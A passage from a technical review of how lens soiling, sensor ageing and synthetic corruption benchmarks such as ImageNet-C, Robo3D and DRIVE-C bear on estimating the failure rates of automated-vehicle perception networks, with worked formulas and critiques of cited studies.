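Beránek and colleagues made a new split that keeps each run together. Their best network labelled 94.0 per cent of pixels correctly, but they did not correct the test set's labels, so some apparent errors may be errors in the labels. They also proposed clearer definitions, under which dirt is transparent if lines in the scene keep their shape, and semi-transparent if it distorts those lines but objects remain visible.

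Clean areas make up 39 per cent of the pixels in the public images. Valeo's staff put dirt on the lenses deliberately, so this figure does not indicate how often lenses get dirty in normal driving.

Soiling greatly reduces the accuracy of a network that labels every pixel with a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Uřičář and colleagues measured this with mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by their combined area. Artificial dirt lowered the score from 56.6 to 34.8 per cent. A network trained on soiled images scored 48.2 per cent on soiled images and 52.1 per cent on clean ones. But its training included labels for the scene behind the dirt, so it learned to predict what the dirt hid. Wrongly predicting empty road behind a patch of mud could be more dangerous than making no prediction.

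Training on generated dirt worked less well than training on real dirt. A dirt detector trained on 8,000 generated images scored 47 per cent on real soiled images, compared with 74 per cent when trained on 8,000 real images and 92 per cent when trained on both sets. If the training and test images shared scenes, as they do in the public WoodScape split, the two scores that involved training on real images are too high.

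A recent successor is Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Occluded nuScenes*, which has a co-author from Valeo. It adds dirt, water blur, scratches and WoodScape masks to the camera images of nuScenes, a driving dataset that also contains lidar and radar data. Some of its operators do not match the conditions they stand for:

- The dirt operator adds a layer to the image without first removing any of the scene's light. If the pedestrian and background from the earlier example lie behind an even part of this layer, they still differ by 50, unless one of the values reaches the end of the scale. Real mud would hide the difference.
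- The operator for WoodScape masks blurs the image inside the mask. A mask that an annotator drew around opaque mud therefore produces a hazy patch.
- To simulate a failed radar, the program removes one of the five radars at random in each frame. A real radar that fails usually stays off, and a system that combines frames over time would find the simulated failure much easier to handle.

For lidar, Kumar and colleagues can remove all points within a chosen angle, such as 30 degrees, to represent vehicles and other objects that block the view. This method suits mud on the sensor window better, because mud hides objects at any distance, whereas a vehicle hides only those behind it.

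### How long the dirt stays

The simplest model of soiling over time has two states, clean and dirty. The sensor is clean for a while, then dirty for a while, and the cycle repeats. In the long run,

share of dirty time = mean dirty time / (mean clean time + mean dirty time)

Suppose a lens stays clean for 40 hours of driving on average and then dirty for half an hour. It is dirty for 0.5 / 40.5 = 1.2 per cent of the time. Quite different patterns can have the same share:

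| Pattern | Mean clean time | Mean dirty time | Episodes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud until the next wash | 40 hours | 30 minutes | 0.025 |
| Brief splashes | 4 minutes | 3 seconds | 15 |
| A separate random draw for each image, at 30 images per second | 2.7 seconds | 1/30 second | about 1,300 |

A test that scores images one at a time could give the same result for a single bad image, a three-second splash and mud that stays on the lens for half an hour. On the road, object-tracking software can bridge the single bad image and perhaps the splash, but a car travelling at 72 kilometres per hour covers 36 kilometres before the mud is washed off. A program that samples lens dirt independently for each image therefore greatly understates the danger of soiling. It should sample a mask and a duration at the start of each soiling episode, and keep the mask until the episode ends.

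*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides software with 94 routines that degrade camera, lidar or radar data. The software can apply these routines in bursts of consecutive frames, but the user still needs realistic durations for the bursts.

Wipers and washers shorten the dirty time. If a cleaning system detects and removes the dirt within 15 seconds in 90 per cent of cases, and the dirt stays for the full half hour in the rest, the mean dirty time falls to 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 1,800 = 194 seconds. The share of dirty time falls to 0.13 per cent. Failed cleanings account for 93 per cent of the remaining dirty time, so the first place to look for a further reduction in risk is why cleaning fails, for example because the washer tank is empty or the software does not detect the dirt.

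False alarms also matter because they use up water. In one test of whole-image classification, Uřičář and colleagues' *SoilingNet* detector had a true positive rate of 58 per cent and a false positive rate of 14 per cent. At those rates, if the lens is dirty 1.2 per cent of the time and the detector judges each image separately, only about one alarm in 20 will be correct. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) suggests combining images over time, which could help distinguish lasting dirt from something that briefly blocks the view.

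Cleaning can disturb the image, because a wiper crosses the view and detergent can leave foam, which Valeo's researchers list as a kind of soiling. Cleaning may also be ineffective in heavy spray. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* reports that an active cleaning system could not keep the view clear close behind another vehicle, because new spray kept hitting the windscreen. The mean clean time should therefore depend on weather and traffic, since rain and wet roads make soiling more likely.

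A dust film has no clear beginning, so two states, clean and dirty, are too few to model it. *Benchmarking LiDAR Sensors for Development and Evaluation of Automotive Perception* (2020) notes that simple maintenance can control road dirt that builds up over a long time. A better model lets the film's opacity rise between washes. If opacity rises steadily from 0 to 20 per cent, it is above 10 per cent for half the time.

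### Hot pixels

Sensor ageing is a lasting change in a sensor or its optics over its service life. The best-measured example is the hot pixel, a camera pixel that gives a signal even in complete darkness. *Image Degradation due to Interacting Adjacent Hot Pixels* attributes these defects to cosmic rays. The false signal is

b + dT

where T is the exposure time, d is the rate at which the signal grows during the exposure, and b is an offset that is present however short the exposure is. In one example measured by Meneses (2021), in *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?*, b is 0.10 and d is 1.86 per second, apparently on a scale where white is 1. At an exposure of 10 milliseconds the false signal is 0.12, and most of it comes from the offset. That is a small error in a bright daytime image but a conspicuous dot in a dark one.

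Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects*, found that the growth rate depends on pixel size and gain. They later extended the measurements to phone cameras with much smaller pixels, as Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2018) describe in *Exploring Hot Pixel Characteristics for 7 to 1.3 micron Pixels*. Meneses, who worked in the same group, gives this formula for CMOS sensors, the usual type in cars and phones:

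N = 0.076 S^(−3.15) ISO^0.522

N is the number of new hot pixels per year per square millimetre of sensor, S is the pixel width in micrometres, and ISO is the camera's gain setting. Higher gain makes weaker defects visible. Halving the pixel width makes defects about nine times as frequent per square millimetre.

A sensor with 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, each 2.1 micrometres wide, has an area of 37 square millimetres. At ISO 800, the formula gives about 9 new hot pixels per year, or 130 after 15 years, which is one pixel in about 63,000.

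A hot pixel's error spreads when the camera works out full colour for every pixel. With the simplest method, a hot red pixel passes half of its error to each of the four pixels directly above, below, left and right of it, and a quarter to each of the four diagonal ones. Compression can spread the error further. Two hot pixels close together do more damage than two far apart. In this example, the chance that at least one pair lies within two rows and two columns of each other is about 2.5 per cent.

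To simulate a sensor of a given age, a program can draw the number of hot pixels from a Poisson distribution with the mean from the formula, place them at random and add their signals before colour processing. The hot pixels must stay in the same positions in every image.

The formula comes from single-lens reflex cameras and phones, not car cameras. In an earlier fit with nearly the same values, the uncertainty in the constant alone could change the result by a factor of 1.8 in either direction. A car camera may also run hotter, which increases the false signal, or it may replace known defective pixels with values from their neighbours. Meneses tested whether people notice the damage, not whether a neural network makes more mistakes. He does warn that hot pixels could become a safety problem in self-driving cars, because some manufacturers aim for up to 20 years of use.

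### Other kinds of ageing

Clouded or scratched optics scatter light across the image. A program can simulate this with a glare spread function that moves a growing share of the light away from its proper place. Kumar and colleagues instead overlay a picture of scratches on the image, which leaves out how a real scratch lights up when the sun or a headlamp shines on it.

As a sensor's colour filters fade, they let through more light of the wrong colour. A simple model moves each pixel's red, green and blue values part of the way towards their average. For example, a shift of 20 per cent changes a red traffic light's values from 200, 20 and 20 to 176, 32 and 32. The camera's white balance may then change the colours again.

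A sensor's alignment drifts as vibration and temperature changes move the sensor or its parts. A camera that has turned by half a degree still produces a sharp image, but the system places an object 50 metres away 44 centimetres to one side. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, lidar points projected onto its image also land about 9 pixels from the objects they belong to. An image-quality score would not reveal this error, so the model has to change the sensor's position or angle, not the image quality.

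Possenti and colleagues describe how a lidar's laser diodes lose power with age and its detectors become less sensitive or noisier. Wear in the rotating parts can lower the scan rate and narrow the field of view. If the laser loses 20 per cent of its power, the lidar's maximum range falls by a factor of the square root of 0.8, from 120 to 107 metres.

Measurements of how quickly these changes occur in vehicles on the road seem to be scarce, and laboratory results are mixed. *Development of a method to predict image sensor remaining useful lifetime* reports that ageing affected an image sensor too little for the study to predict its remaining life, and that rain and fog had much larger effects. Theuwissen (2024), in *Reliability Issues with Automotive CMOS Image Sensors*, tested a commercial sensor intended for cars under stresses such as heat and humidity. Most of the tests produced no failures,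 but some revealed a clear problem with the sensor's performance.

To get a yearly rate from such tests, an engineer also needs to know how much heat, humidity and vibration a vehicle experiences. Until measurements from used vehicles are available, the engineer can assume a range, such as a loss of 0 to 30 per cent of laser power over the vehicle's life, and test the system across it.

### One distribution for each age

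Because sensors age, a perception system has a different input distribution at each point in its service life. With p(x | a) as the distribution for sensors of age a, and w(a) as the share of operating time by vehicles of that age, the distribution for the fleet is

p(x) = Σ w(a) p(x | a)

Suppose a system misses 1.0 per cent of pedestrians while its sensors are less than five years old and 1.5 per cent afterwards. Once vehicles with older sensors do 60 per cent of the driving, the fleet's miss rate will have risen from 1.0 to 1.3 per cent, even if the weather, roads and software stay the same. Tests that use only new sensors would not detect this increase.

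The right measure of a sensor's age depends on the kind of wear. Hot pixels accumulate with calendar time, because cosmic rays hit the sensor even when the car is parked. Laser wear depends more on operating hours, and scratches depend more on distance and road surface. A taxi and a private car of the same age can therefore have sensors in very different condition. According to *Data driven degradation of automotive sensors and effect analysis* (2021), each vehicle's own exposure to the environment can make its behaviour unpredictable. Repairs such as a new lens or a recalibration reset one kind of ageing but not the others.

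### When degradation becomes a fault

Mud on a working camera clearly falls under ISO 21448, and a failed laser is a malfunction under ISO 26262, but a weak laser is harder to classify.

Possenti and colleagues sort problems by cause, assigning those from hardware, calibration and software to ISO 26262 and those from dirt and other outside influences to ISO 21448. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024) instead treat misalignment and reduced light output as performance insufficiencies under ISO 21448. They list potholes and gravel roads among the possible triggers for misalignment.

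Even sorting by cause leaves some cases unclear. Possenti and colleagues list a worn seal that lets in moisture as a hardware fault, but salt and humidity that corrode a seal as an environmental one, though the image may look the same in both cases.

The sensor's specification is a practical basis for separating normal ageing from faults, because ISO 26262 defines a fault as an *abnormal* condition that can cause a failure. If the specification allows the laser to lose 20 per cent of its power over 15 years, a loss of 15 per cent is normal. Any resulting hazard belongs under ISO 21448, because the designers should have planned for a laser of that strength. A loss of 30 per cent is outside the specification and counts as a fault.

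A vehicle may be unable to distinguish dirt on a lidar's window from an ageing laser. A dust film that lets 80 per cent of the light through each way weakens the returns as much as a 36 per cent loss of laser power. Washing the window helps to distinguish the two, because the lidar's range recovers if dirt was the cause.

Separate teams often handle the two standards, and each may assume the other problem is absent. Suppose a vehicle needs a lidar range of 90 metres. One team takes an aged laser, which has lost 20 per cent of its power, tests it behind a clean window and measures 107 metres. The other tests a new laser behind the dust film and measures 96 metres. Both tests pass, but the aged laser behind the dust film reaches only 86 metres.

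## Corruption benchmarks and what their severity levels measure

Many published figures on how well perception networks perform in bad weather, poor light and dirt come from corruption benchmarks. A corruption benchmark applies a fixed list of corruption operators to clean data at a few set severity levels, so that researchers can compare networks on the same degraded images. To use such a result in a reliability estimate, an engineer has to know which real conditions each level represents.

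### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The usual format comes from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 corruptions:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression

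Each of the 15 main corruptions has five severity levels, which makes 75 sets of test images. Researchers can use four extra corruptions, including spatters of rain or mud on the lens, to tune a network before the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the main 15 because they want to measure how well a network performs on corruptions it was not trained on.

The score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E(f, c, s) is the share of images that network f classifies wrongly under corruption c at level s, the corruption error is

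CE(f, c) = Σ E(f, c, s) / Σ E(AlexNet, c, s), with both sums over s = 1 to 5

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100 per cent by definition, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a later network, has an mCE of 76.7 per cent, which means that it makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, averaged over the corruptions. To convert its corruption error for fog into an error rate, a reader would also need AlexNet's error rate in fog.

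A relative version of the score first subtracts each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones. ResNet-50 scores 105 per cent on this measure, which means it loses slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does. Most of its advantage on the original score comes from its much lower error on clean images, 23.9 per cent against AlexNet's 43.5.

The mCE gives all corruptions and all severity levels equal weight, however often each occurs in the real world, and this can change which of two networks appears more accurate. Suppose network A misclassifies 10, 12, 15, 30 and 60 per cent of images at the five levels of fog, and network B misclassifies 16, 18, 20, 26 and 40 per cent. B has the lower average, 24.0 per cent against 25.4. But if 80 per cent of foggy driving takes place at level 1, and 12, 5, 2 and 1 per cent at levels 2 to 5, A has the lower error rate, 11.4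 per cent against 16.9.

Nobody can look up such shares for ImageNet-C because its fog levels do not correspond to any visibility in metres. The benchmark creates fog by laying a random cloud pattern over a photograph without using a depth map.

### From photographs to driving scenes and lidar

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) extended the scheme to object detection, including in driving scenes, in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They also released software that applies the corruptions to any image, which made it easy to create further versions. For example, COCO-C is a corrupted version of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects.

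Most of the corruptions leave objects where they are, so the original bounding boxes remain valid. Elastic transformation moves parts of the image, and Becker and colleagues warn that some of a detector's apparent errors then come from boxes that no longer fit.

*3D Common Corruptions* (2022) takes the geometry of the scene into account, whereas a flat image filter can put as much fog in front of a car 5 metres away as in front of one 100 metres away. Vinaykumar and Kamasani credit the benchmark with exposing failures that flat filters miss.

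Robo3D, from 2023, applies the scheme to lidar, with eight corruptions at three levels. Its score is calculated like the mCE, but with error defined as one minus the mean intersection over union, and with MinkowskiNet instead of AlexNet as the baseline network. Abou Haidar and colleagues used Robo3D to test current networks that assign a class to every lidar point. The table compares one of them, HARP-NeXt, with MinkowskiNet on nuScenes data. The last column is calculated from the other two.

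| Corruption | HARP-NeXt, mean IoU (%) | MinkowskiNet, mean IoU (%) | Corruption error of HARP-NeXt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 72.2 | 53.6 | 60 |
| Wet ground | 75.9 | 73.9 | 92 |
| Snow | 65.6 | 40.4 | 58 |
| Motion blur | 34.9 | 73.4 | 245 |
| Missing beams | 67.8 | 68.5 | 102 |
| Crosstalk between lidars | 67.3 | 26.6 | 45 |
| Incomplete echoes | 56.1 | 63.8 | 121 |
| Different sensor | 39.6 | 51.0 | 123 |

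HARP-NeXt has an mCE of 105.7 per cent, so by this score it is less robust than MinkowskiNet. But it does far better in fog and snow, and its plain average over the eight corruptions is higher, at 59.9 per cent against 56.4. Its mCE is worse because of motion blur, where MinkowskiNet makes so few errors that dividing HARP-NeXt's errors by them gives a very large ratio. Without motion blur, HARP-NeXt's mCE would be 86 per cent. An operator in a foggy port should therefore use the fog results instead of the mCE.

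DRIVE-C, which Aher released in May 2026, applies the scheme to video from a camera behind a car's windscreen. It has 10 clean clips and 600 corrupted ones, made by applying 12 corruptions at five levels to each clean clip. Each clip lasts 4.3 seconds, so the corrupted clips show the same 43 seconds of driving in 60 versions. Aher recorded the clean clips on two days in Michigan, in sunny or cloudy weather, and all the fog, rain and snow is artificial.

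The five severity levels are 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 on a unitless scale, with the same values for fog, motion blur and JPEG compression. The files list the settings used for each clip, such as the density of the rain streaks, so a user can at least reproduce a level.

Every DRIVE-C clip also has a "sensor health" score between 0 and 1. Aher calculates this score from the severity, so it is bound to fall steadily as severity rises, but he presents that fall as confirmation that the score is well ordered. A network that estimated the score from the images alone did poorly, with an overall correlation of 0.34. Its estimates correlated well with the score for underexposure (0.77) but not for sensor noise (−0.16). DRIVE-C has no boxes around cars or pedestrians, so counting missed pedestrians requires labelling them first.

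### Measuring what a level does to an image

Becker and colleagues classify corruptions by visible effect, such as noise, blur, compression or obstruction, as well as by cause. JPEG compression, for instance, has image processing as its cause and compression as its effect. They then measure how strongly each level changes an image, by applying 59 corruptions from three software packages to 5,000 COCO photographs and comparing each result with the original. They use three measures:

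- **Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR)** depends on the mean squared difference between pixel values (MSE). For values from 0 to 255, PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE) decibels. A typical difference of 25.5 gives 20 decibels and one of 81 gives 10, so a lower PSNR means a stronger corruption.
- **Structural similarity (SSIM)** compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of light and dark in matching parts of the two images. Identical images score 1.
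- **Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS)** feeds both images into a trained neural network and compares the signals inside it. Identical images score 0, and a higher value means a stronger corruption.

The table shows results for five corruptions of the ImageNet-C type.

| Corruption | Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatter | PSNR (dB) | 38.7 | 24.8 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
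| Frost | PSNR (dB) | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Frost | LPIPS | 0.248 | 0.342 | 0.394 | 0.403 | 0.434 |
| Elastic transformation | PSNR (dB) | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| Fog | PSNR (dB) | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Fog | LPIPS | 0.206 | 0.255 | 0.311 | 0.340 | 0.404 |
| Defocus blur | PSNR (dB) | 24.6 | 23.6 | 22.2 | 21.4 | 20.7 |
| Defocus blur | LPIPS | 0.276 | 0.340 | 0.428 | 0.489 | 0.534 |

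The severity levels are unevenly spaced. The PSNR for spatter falls by 14 decibels from level 1 to level 2, then by only 2 to 3 decibels per level. At level 1, the typical pixel differs from the original by about 3 steps out of 255, so the image is close to clean.

Some levels are also in the wrong order. Frost at level 4 changes the pixels less than frost at level 3, although its LPIPS is slightly higher. Elastic transformation is weaker at levels 3 to 5 than at levels 1 and 2, by both PSNR and LPIPS, because some of its lower levels shift larger parts of the image.

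Which of two corruptions is stronger depends on the measure. The mildest fog is stronger than the worst defocus blur when measured by PSNR, because fog brightens every pixel, but weaker than the mildest defocus blur when measured by LPIPS. A chart that shows both corruptions at "level 3" therefore does not compare equal amounts of degradation.

The same severity level can also produce different amounts of corruption in different software packages. Gaussian blur at level 3 in a package from image-quality research gives a PSNR of 27.4 decibels, about the same as level 1 in the ImageNet-C package (27.5). Level 1 in the image-quality package leaves the picture unchanged.

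Some of the figures look like the result of software faults. In the image-quality package, five of the 24 corruptions, including impulse noise, had no measurable effect at any level. Its linear contrast change has a PSNR of 0.9 decibels at level 1, or a typical difference of 230 steps out of 255. An ordinary photograph cannot change that much, because a mid-grey pixel can move by at most 128 steps. Becker and colleagues report that detectors lose less accuracy on this package than on ImageNet-C corruptions at the same level, which they attribute to the package being designed to cover visible differences in quality. The five ineffective corruptions may account for part of the gap.

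The SSIM figures also appear to come from two different calculations. Gaussian blur at level 5 has nearly the same PSNR and a similar LPIPS in both packages, but its distance from perfect SSIM is 0.032 in one and 0.393 in the other.

Becker and colleagues present the measurements as a description of the images and do not claim that they predict how hard an image is for a detector. All three measures also need a clean version of the same picture. They can rank simulated fogs by strength, but they cannot assign a severity level to a real foggy photograph because it has no clean version.

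### Tying the levels to something outside the benchmark

A designer can tie a severity scale to a physical parameter, such as the extinction coefficient of fog. Weather stations record visibility, so an engineer can look up how often fog with a given coefficient occurs. The same level may still be easy in a car park and very hard on a motorway, because fog reduces the contrast of distant objects more. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a car 10 metres away keeps 74 per cent of its contrast and one 80 metres away keeps 9 per cent.

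Some physical quantities also don't fully describe a condition on their own. Vinaykumar and Kamasani give their strongest smoke an optical depth of 1.39. Optical depth is the extinction coefficient multiplied by the length of the light's path, so this value corresponds to a visibility of about 216 metres if the drone looks through 100 metres of smoke, but about 108 metres if it looks through 50 metres.

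Stops of light have a similar problem because they are relative to the original photograph. A scene in direct sun at 80,000 lux, darkened by 4.47 stops, still has about 3,600 lux, roughly the light of an overcast day. Scales in stops also differ between benchmarks. The darkest level in *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), a benchmark for networks that count people in crowds, keeps a fifth of the light, a loss of 2.3 stops. That falls between the first and second of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's three levels.

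Where no physical parameter is available, an image statistic can at least put the severity levels in order. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose a statistic for each corruption, such as overall contrast for smoke, and checked on 20 images that its average consistently rose or consistently fell from one level to the next. This check can catch reversals like those in elastic transformation. The check did not work for rain, because streaks add edges to an image while the veil of distant drops blurs them, so they defined the rain levels by the number of streaks per megapixel.

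Corruptions with similar image statistics can differ greatly in how hard they make detection. The strongest smoke and the strongest dust leave images with almost the same contrast, 0.0475 and 0.0489, but one detector found 39.1 per cent of the people in the smoke and only 5.8 per cent in the dust. The simulated dust is brown and coarse-grained, and overall contrast measures neither property.

The effect of a severity level also depends on the size of the objects. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scale motion blur to the size of the whole picture, so at level 3, the highest, it is 100 pixels long in the HERIDAL images and 16 in the SARD images. In both datasets, most people have bounding boxes with an area between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels. The same level therefore produces blur that is longer than most people in HERIDAL but much shorter than most people in SARD.

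Hasan and Peng avoid this by setting the blur length to 5, 15 or 25 per cent of the typical distance between neighbouring heads. These levels suit the task better, but they don't correspond to fixed amounts of camera shake. The same shake can be "light" in a picture of a sparse crowd and "high" in a picture of a dense one, so a record of camera vibration would not be enough to work out how often each level occurs.

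Hasan and Peng check their simulated rain and snow against real photographs. They compared photographs labelled as rain or snow with clean ones and kept two statistics that distinguished each kind of weather from clear conditions. These were contrast and colour saturation for rain, and brightness and saturation for snow. Each simulated level must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs on these statistics. For example, if those percentiles for contrast in rain were 0.12 and 0.25, a simulated rain level with a contrast of 0.08 would fail.

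This rules out rain that looks far stronger or weaker than in most real pictures. It does not ensure that the streaks have a realistic shape or that a network reacts to them as it would to real rain, and Hasan and Peng say their results may not transfer. The percentiles describe a collection of crowd photographs, not hours of operation. People may take fewer pictures in a downpour, so the 90th percentile of the photographs could be milder than the 90th percentile of rainy hours. The procedure also leaves out the most extreme tenth at each end, and one of those tails may contain the most dangerous weather.

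The check covers only two of the 23 corruptions in *CrowdCC*, and it does not make different corruptions comparable. Blurring the distant part of the scene increased counting error the most, by an average of 99 per cent. That average combines increases of 18 per cent at the light level and 182 per cent at the high level, so a different choice of levels could have changed the ranking.

### Using human vision as the limit

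Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set the limit at the point where people begin to make more mistakes. They measure the change in an image as

Δ = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives. Δ is 0 for an unchanged image and 1 when nothing recognisable remains. About 2,000 people judged whether images shown for a fifth of a second each contained a car. For each of eight corruptions, the team sorted the answers by Δ and looked for the value at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the original images.

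The limit on ImageNet photographs was 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for defocus blur. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurry pictures, the limit for frost was only 0.61. The limit therefore depends on both the images and the corruption, and a developer would have to measure it again for a different kind of camera. It also depends on the number of answers, because with fewer answers a small drop in accuracy is harder to detect and the limit comes out too high.

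ImageNet-C does not follow these limits. Its strongest frost, defocus blur and Gaussian noise are within the range people tolerate, but its strongest brightness change exceeds it. Hu and colleagues tested 13 networks within the human range, and none met the study's requirements with 95 per cent confidence. The requirements are strict because they allow no drop in accuracy. With Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 99.5 to 99.1 per cent.

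A limit based on human vision gives developers a reason to treat failures below it as defects, but it does not cover more severe conditions. An automated car will still meet fog that people cannot see through, where it has to slow down or stop. The experiment also differs from driving, because a driver watches a moving scene for much longer than a fifth of a second and has to judge distance and speed as well as recognise cars.

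Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced the five levels with the whole range of Δ. They collected answers from 7,718 people on 14 corruptions and drew a curve a(Δ) of accuracy against Δ for people and for each network. The score is the area under the curve:

R = ∫ a(Δ) dΔ, from Δ = 0 to Δ = 1

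No network matched people over the whole range. The comparison also showed that ImageNet-C leaves much of the range untested.

The area gives every value of Δ equal weight. Shen and colleagues point out that other weights may suit some uses better, such as more weight on heavy snow for a vehicle in the Arctic. An operational accuracy would be ∫ a(Δ) p(Δ) dΔ, where p(Δ) is the probability density of Δ in use. But measuring Δ requires a clean version of each image, so nobody can estimate p(Δ) directly from ordinary recordings of bad weather.

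### Perturbation sets and proofs

A benchmark tests a network at only a few severities, so a network could pass fog at levels 3 and 4 and still fail in a narrow band between them. Testing at random severities helps, because if a network passes at 300 severities drawn at random, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails over less than 1 per cent of the range. A narrow band of failures could still remain.

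A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no such band exists. It works on a perturbation set, which contains every version of an image that a stated range of changes can produce. For fog with a visibility of at least 200 metres, the set for a clean image x is

S(x) = { C(x; fog, β) : 0 ≤ β ≤ 0.015 per metre }

One common method calculates the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take and carries these bounds through the network layer by layer. The black car from the earlier fog example would have a brightness between 20 and 115 at 50 metres. If the lowest possible score for "car" is above the highest possible score for "empty road", no fog in the range can change the network's choice between the two.

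The bounds are often too wide because the method treats the pixels as independent. It allows dense fog at one pixel and clear air at the next, although β is the same everywhere in the simulated fog. A proof can therefore fail even when the network makes no mistake. More exact methods track the β that all pixels share, but they need more computation.

Much research on verification instead considers the set of images in which every pixel value may rise or fall by a small amount, typically at most 8 steps out of 255. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast worst-case performance on such a set with the average performance over common corruptions that they measure. Even light fog, with a visibility of 600 metres, changes the black car above by about 40 steps, so a proof for the small set does not cover it.

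A proof for the fog set still does not give a failure rate. Let q be the probability that the severity falls within the range when there is fog, and let v be the share of images for which the clean output is correct and the proof succeeds. The correctness condition is necessary because a network that overlooks a pedestrian in clear air and in every fog also has an unchanged output. If the density of the fog is independent of the scene, then for simulated fog

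P(error in fog) ≤ 1 − q v

With q = 0.90 and v = 0.95, the error probability is at most 14.5 per cent. Even if the proof succeeded for every image and every clean output were correct, the limit would be 10 per cent, because the proof does not cover fog with visibility below 200 metres. In a port where 40 per cent of foggy hours have visibility that low, this limit would rise to 40 per cent for the same network and proof. The actual error rate could be far lower, since the network may also work in denser fog.

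An engineer can estimate q from visibility records because the proof's range is in a physical unit. The engineer would have no records to use for a range such as "levels 1 to 3".

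## Whether simulated conditions predict performance in real ones

A proof or benchmark score obtained with simulated fog applies to real driving only if simulated fog affects a network the way real fog does. Engineers use simulated conditions to choose between networks, to estimate how often a network will fail, and to train networks for bad weather. A simulation that is good enough for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

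Suppose three networks miss 5, 10 and 15 per cent of pedestrians in simulated fog, and 20, 25 and 30 per cent in real fog. The simulation ranks the networks correctly, and the correlation between simulated and real miss rates is 1, but the simulation understates every miss rate by 15 percentage points. Finding out whether training on the simulated fog would reduce misses in real fog takes a separate experiment.

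### Ranking networks

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether networks that do well on synthetic corruptions also do well in real bad weather. They used segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, trained on Cityscapes' clear street photographs. They list 26 combinations of network design and size, from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023).

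The synthetic test applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at severity level 3, to Cityscapes validation images. The real test used ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, which contains photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. The team measured each network's mean intersection over union on both tests and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. The last column of the table gives the square of this correlation, which is the share of the variation in real scores that a linear function of the synthetic scores accounts for.

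| Synthetic corruption | Real images | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones and that researchers need not go out to photograph bad weather. Elsewhere they limit the conclusion to comparisons between networks ("relative analysis") and say that synthetic fog and brightness fail to capture the real conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same comparison and counts even the weak correlations for fog and brightness as support. That goes too far, because a score that accounts for 12 per cent of the variation is a poor basis for choosing a network for a foggy port.

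The small number of networks also makes the correlations imprecise. With 26 independent networks, a correlation of 0.349 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.65, so the true value could be zero or fairly strong. The interval for snow would be 0.72 to 0.94, which is strong even at the lower end. Many of the 26 networks share components, so the real uncertainty is larger in both cases.

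The strong correlation for the mean may have little to do with weather, because newer and larger networks tend to do better on most images, clean or corrupted. None of the reported correlations compares accuracy on ACDC with accuracy on clean Cityscapes images. That comparison would show how much the corruptions add to the prediction. A high correlation also doesn't mean that a simulation resembles the weather. The frost operator lays a picture of ice over the photograph, yet it predicted performance in real fog better than the fog operator did.

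Testing only one severity level could also have affected the results. Agnihotri and colleagues chose level 3 because they considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong, and they list other levels as future work. But Becker and colleagues measured frost as stronger than fog at level 3, which may explain part of frost's advantage.

The low correlation for night may have a simpler cause. The brightness operator in ImageNet-C appears to lighten images by adding a constant to every pixel's brightness. If the team used it unchanged, they compared overexposed daylight with real night, and the correlation of 0.270 provides almost no evidence about simulated darkness. The code is worth checking before reusing the figure.

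Developers also usually choose between two versions of one network whose scores differ by a point or two. A correlation across very different networks, such as one from 2015 and one from 2023, doesn't show that synthetic corruptions can rank such similar versions correctly. The statistics-based calibration by Hasan and Peng doesn't show this either, since it compares the appearance of images rather than the ranking of networks.

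### Failure rates in chamber fog and computed fog

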